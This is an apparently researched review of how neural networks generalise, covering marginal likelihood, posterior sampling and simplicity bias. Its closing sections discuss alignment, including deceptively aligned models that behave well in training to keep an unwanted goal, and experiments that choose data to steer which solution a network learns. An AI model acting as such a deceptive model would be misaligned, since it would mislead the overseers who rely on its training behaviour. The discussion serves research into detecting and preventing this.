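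*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) shows that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with performance on new data. This can happen because the marginal likelihood is the probability of the first label under the prior, times the probability of the second label given the first, and so on. It therefore penalizes a model for poor predictions made before it had learned much, while test error depends only on how the model predicts at the end of training.

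Suppose model A gives each of the first 200 labels a probability of 0.5 and each of the next 800 a probability of 0.99, while model B gives each of the 1,000 labels a probability of 0.9. The log marginal likelihood is −147 for A and −105 for B, so B's marginal likelihood is about e^41 times as high, even though A is now the far better predictor.

Singular learning theory leads to the same conclusion. The negative log marginal likelihood is the free energy of the whole weight space, and it includes a constant for the overall size of the region of good weights. The expected error of the posterior average is λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples, and it has no such constant. Two models with equal losses and learning coefficients can therefore have the same expected error but very different marginal likelihoods.

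The PAC-Bayes bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues gives some support for comparing models by their marginal likelihood, P(S), because the bound on error falls as P(S) rises. But a low P(S) doesn't imply a high error, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the model with the higher P(S) will predict better. The bound ranked three data sets correctly for a fixed architecture, though choosing between architectures on one data set is a different task.

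Another defence is that the score measures how likely each model was to produce the data before anyone had seen them. That is a legitimate thing to measure, but it does not forecast test error. Lotfi's partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, keeps the Bayesian framework but scores only the later labels, given the earlier ones. In the example, A scores −8 and B −84 on the labels after the first 200, so the ranking now matches how well they predict. Lotfi found that the conditional score follows generalisation more closely and is useful for tuning large models.

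### Better samplers and larger networks

Sampling has become much faster since the HMC experiments. Sommer, Nozadze and Rügamer (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, report speedups of up to ten times over a leading automatic version of HMC, with predictions at least as good. Their sampler still used the whole training set at every step. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, adapted it to small batches, replacing the added noise with the noise that comes from using batches. They proved that this gives the right posterior, in the limit of infinitely small steps, if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but not if it is uneven. Rescaling the gradients to even out the noise removed much of the error in tests on artificial distributions.

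Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, who argue for wider use of sampling, collect results for larger networks:

| Network and task | Measure | Trained baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11 million weights, CIFAR10 | Accuracy | 90% (deep ensemble) | 91% |
| | Average log probability of the right answer | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, 22 million weights, ten ImageNet classes | Accuracy | 77% (deep ensemble) | 77% |
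| | Average log probability of the right answer | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Llama 3 language model, 218 million of 8 billion weights sampled | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 (SGD) | 4.40 |
| | Score for detecting unfamiliar inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Sampling improves accuracy by at most one percentage point over deep ensembles. The HMC results on clean images were similar, with averages over draws and over trained networks close in accuracy. Sampling mainly improves the predicted probabilities. For the vision transformer, the typical probability of the right answer rises from 0.37 to 0.46. For the language model, sampling made the network better at recognising unfamiliar inputs but worse at predicting English text.

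*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared deep ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian networks, in which each network approximated the posterior around one solution. When the ensembles were large enough, the deep ensembles did as well or better on data like the training data. However, in an example from Sommer and Rügamer with a small regression network, it took 35 trained networks to match the predictions from one sampling chain of 1,000 draws. Ensemble size matters in both comparisons, so an advantage over a small ensemble may disappear with a larger one.

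The newer samplers also usually start each chain from a trained network, because a chain that starts from a random prior draw can take a very long time to reach good weights. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that in large networks a chain explores only a local region, and that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of computation. Their results therefore show what sampling adds to training, but not how well a network would predict if the posterior alone, rather than SGD, had determined the region.

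## When a preference for simplicity helps and when it misleads

Both camps hold that networks predict well because they end up at simple solutions. Wherever this preference comes from, it helps only if the rule behind the data is simple in the same sense as those solutions. If it isn't, a network can fit its training set perfectly and still learn the wrong rule.

### Why some match is necessary

According to no-free-lunch theorems, no learning algorithm does well on every problem. Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no answers, and a learner has seen the labels of six of the eight possible inputs. There are four ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely, every learner gets one of the two right on average. A learner that always picks the simplest labeling does better than this on some targets and worse on others, by the same total amount.

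Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem hardly limits machine learning in practice, because real problems are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible labellings. Almost all long strings of labels are incompressible. Fewer than one in 500 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string. Real data usually have much shorter descriptions, and on such data a preference for low complexity is enough for learning.

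That argument applies to ideal learners with unlimited computing time. But SGD cannot learn every function that has a short description, such as the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography. To find out which regularities count as simple for a network, researchers have studied the order in which networks learn them.

### What networks learn first

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks during training with linear classifiers, which can only draw a flat boundary. They measured how much information a network's predictions carry about the true labels, and how much of that information a linear classifier's predictions already provide. In one task, separating the first five classes of CIFAR10 from the last five, the linear classifier provided 80% of the network's information when the network first performed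 as well as the linear classifier. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels provided only 31%.

The network later fitted the whole training set, but the part explained by the linear classifier did not shrink. Since a linear classifier generalises by itself, this helps to explain why a network that has memorised its training data can still predict well. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that the early network's answers largely agree with those of a linear classifier, not that its boundary is flat.

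Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied the data instead of the function. They trained a ResNet-18 on several imitations of CIFAR10, starting from the same weights each time, and tested it on real images. Each imitation preserved more of the real images' statistics than the one before. The simplest kept only the average image of each class and the covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together.

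| Training images | Steps for which test accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Random images with the right means and covariances | about 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | about 1,000 |
| More realistic images from a diffusion model | about 2,000 |

So for the first 50 steps or so, the network gained nothing from finer detail in the real images. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order in a single artificial neuron, which first relied on the difference between the class means, then corrected for the covariances, and only later used higher-order statistics. A single neuron's decision boundary is always flat, so its function never became more complex. The order in which a network uses statistics is therefore separate from the complexity of its function.

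In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In one test, they adjusted each pixel's brightness in images of one class to match the range of values in another class. An edited dog still looks like a dog, but between about 16 and 4,000 training steps, networks tended to put such images in the class that had supplied the pixel values. In another test, they generated images from the means and covariances of each class. The CIFAR10 versions look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person, but networks classified them well early in training and lost this ability later.

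In text, the low-order statistics are the frequencies of single tokens (words or parts of words) and of short sequences of them. Belrose and colleagues tested language models on text generated from these frequencies alone. During training, the models first got better at predicting this text, then got worse, and later improved again because they had learned to infer the frequencies from the preceding text. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found a similar order in their transformers, which stopped improving on interactions among a few tokens while still learning interactions among many.

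These findings may reflect the data as much as the learner. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper, suggests that networks may learn the most frequent patterns first, and that nature, or the way people collect data, makes low-order patterns frequent. Work on grammar gives this some support. To turn a statement into a question, a language model can move either the main clause's auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary verb in the sentence. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports that the training data determine which rule a model prefers. Other researchers had argued that transformers prefer the main-clause rule because it is simpler.

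Theory covers only narrow cases. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Adsera and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture that SGD learns a function in jumps and that the largest jump determines the training time. With d inputs, the number of steps would grow as a power of d, and that power would rise with the size of the largest jump. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ needs only small jumps, because each term adds one new input. The function x₁x₂x₃ needs a larger jump, because the network must find all three inputs at once. Abbe et al. prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and a restricted form of SGD.

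### Networks that ignore all but the simplest feature

Learning the simple pattern first does no harm if the network later learns the others too. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data sets on which the network never learns the others. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes using that feature alone.

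In one data set, each example has 50 coordinates. On the first coordinate, positive and negative examples lie on opposite sides of zero, so a single threshold separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. The label can be predicted perfectly from any one coordinate.

To see which coordinates a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples, which breaks its connection to the label. They scored how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple coordinate but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all 49 complex coordinates together. The result was the same with 249 complex coordinates. The networks could learn the complex coordinates, because they reached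 100% accuracy once Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

They found the same pattern in images. Each picture in their MNIST-CIFAR data set has a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, and the training set has 50,000 pictures. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks all relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph with one from the other class had no effect, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%.

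A classifier that used all 50 coordinates would have a much larger margin than one that used only one, but the margin theorems for deep networks don't rule out the smaller margin. Shah and colleagues proved that, on a simplified version of the data, a network with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent relies almost entirely on the simple coordinate. The small margin also makes such networks easy to fool. When the researchers looked for one small change that would mislead a network on most inputs, over 99% of the change fell on the simple feature.

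Simplicity bias can lower even ordinary test accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple coordinate noisy, so it could predict only 95% of labels, and left the complex ones perfect. The networks still ignored the complex coordinates and scored about 95% on test data, although they could have scored 100%. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised most of the examples that the noisy feature got wrong. Tuning step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help, and neither did ensembles or training on deliberately perturbed examples.

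### How general the effect is

Shah and colleagues designed these data sets to separate simple features from complex ones, and features in real images are rarely so distinct. Their results also come only from networks trained with SGD and its variants. A network chosen at random from all those that fit the data might ignore the complex features too, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the optimiser or the architecture is responsible. Vasudeva and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam relied less on a misleading colour than those trained with SGD, which suggests that the optimiser has some influence.

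Later work has extended and qualified the result. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a general definition of the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can harm a group of examples that is more complex for the model, even when the data are balanced and have no obvious shortcut. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), however, revisits the MNIST-CIFAR task and reports that networks generally do respond to the photograph if one keeps only their top-ranked components. If so, a network may learn a complex feature that its final answers don't use.

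Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when the bias helps and when it hurts. They treat a network as if it were choosing the shortest description of its training labels. A description's length is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to record whatever the rule fails to predict. The first number stays the same as examples are added, while the second grows.

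Their test images show coloured digits, and the task is to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's shape is a reliable cue. Its colour is a simple but unreliable cue, and a watermark at the edge is a complicated cue that predicts the label very well in training but fails elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that the colour rule takes 200 bits to describe, plus 0.6 bits to encode each label. The shape rule takes 2,000 bits plus 0.3 per label, and the watermark rule takes 12,000 plus 0.2.

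| Examples | Colour | Shape | Watermark | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 2,300 | 12,200 | Colour |
| 50,000 | 30,200 | 17,000 | 22,000 | Shape |
| 500,000 | 300,200 | 152,000 | 112,000 | Watermark |

With these numbers, the learner uses the reliable feature only when it has between 6,000 and 100,000 examples. With fewer, the simplicity bias misleads it, and within that range the bias keeps it from relying on the watermark. Beyond 100,000, more data makes it worse on new kinds of images. The free energy formula describes a similar trade-off between fit and complexity.

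Marty and colleagues trained networks on data sets of many sizes and recorded the sizes at which the networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all settings. However, they estimated the complexity of each rule from the number of examples a network needs to learn that feature alone. The result is useful because it shows that one can predict which feature a network will use from how quickly networks learn each one separately, but it doesn't provide an independent measure of simplicity. Real networks also mixed the features near the switching points, which the theory doesn't account for.

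### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Developers mostly work on it by choosing the system's training data, such as examples of good answers or human ratings. Two models can behave identically on all of that data but differently once people use them, so which model training produces depends partly on which solutions the learning algorithm favors.

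Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that the problem remains even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly. They apply the free energy trade-off to an intended solution and a simpler one with slightly higher loss. The posterior concentrates on the simpler solution until there are enough examples for the difference in loss to outweigh the difference in learning coefficient.

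The danger is greatest when the two solutions differ only in rare situations. Suppose the simpler one has an extra loss of 1 on one example in a million, and its learning coefficient is lower by 100. The posterior then concentrates on the simpler solution until there are about 2 billion examples. If the two never differ on the training data, more data of the same kind will not correct this.

This calculation is open to the same doubts as the free energy formula, and two further steps are conjecture. The first is that SGD shares the posterior's preference for simplicity, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state as a hypothesis. They cite experiments in which transformers first approached a simple solution that generalises and then moved to a more complex one that memorises. But the complex solution had the lower training loss, so any method that keeps reducing the loss could produce that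 order. The second is that good behaviour is more complex than its bad imitations. They give reasons for this, such as the many exceptions and edge cases in human values, but they don't measure it.

### Simplicity and deceptive models

The hardest case is a deceptively aligned model, which has a goal its developers don't want and behaves well in training because that serves the goal. It could have the same training loss as an honest model, so the data alone would not favour either. One argument for expecting deception is that almost any long-term goal, including goals far simpler than human values, would give a capable model a reason to behave well in training. A common reply is that a deceptive model must also recognise when it is in training and work out which behaviour will pass, which adds complexity.

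Both arguments compare complexities that nobody knows how to measure in such models. The length of a goal's description, the learning coefficient of the weights and the number of examples needed to learn a behaviour are different quantities, and they may rank the two models differently. The comparison also depends on how SGD arrives at a model. If SGD resembles a random draw, the relevant quantity is the total volume of weights that give each kind of model. If the path of training matters more, a model would first have to become capable of such reasoning, and by then training may already have given it other goals.

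In its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks which choices of optimiser and architecture favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and whether learning coefficients measured during training could predict changes in a model's honesty.

### Choosing the data to change the solution

If the learner's preference among equally good solutions depends on the data, developers might be able to choose data that favour the solution they want. Wang and Murfet tested this on small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. Their training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because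 only the nesting rule rejects them.

For each training example, they estimated how much giving it extra weight would change the local learning coefficient of each solution. They then generated more examples of the two most informative types. An "almost nested" string is correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. An "almost equal" string has nearly equal counts but is in the wrong order for most of its length. Both rules reject both types, so the new data still didn't say which rule was right. They trained 100 networks on each version of the data:

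| Added examples | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings raised the learning coefficient of the nesting solution, as intended, and all 100 networks learned to count. The almost equal strings shifted networks towards nesting. They lowered the coefficient of both solutions, and lowered it further for nesting, whereas Wang and Murfet had expected the shift to come from a higher coefficient for the counting solution.

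The experiment shows that the choice of data can change which of two perfectly fitting rules a network learns, even when the rules agree on every example in the data. It is weaker evidence that the learning coefficient causes the change. An almost nested string goes wrong only at the very end, so checking the order along the way helps a network little, whereas an almost equal string is easy to reject by its order but hard to reject by its count. Gradient descent might respond to that difference whether or not it resembles Bayesian learning. Wang and Murfet call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

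Their method also needs trained examples of both solutions, since it measures how the data affect each one. They had 30 networks to measure and could tell from the omitted strings which rule each had learned. To use the method against deception, researchers would first need a deceptive model and a test to distinguish it from an honest one.
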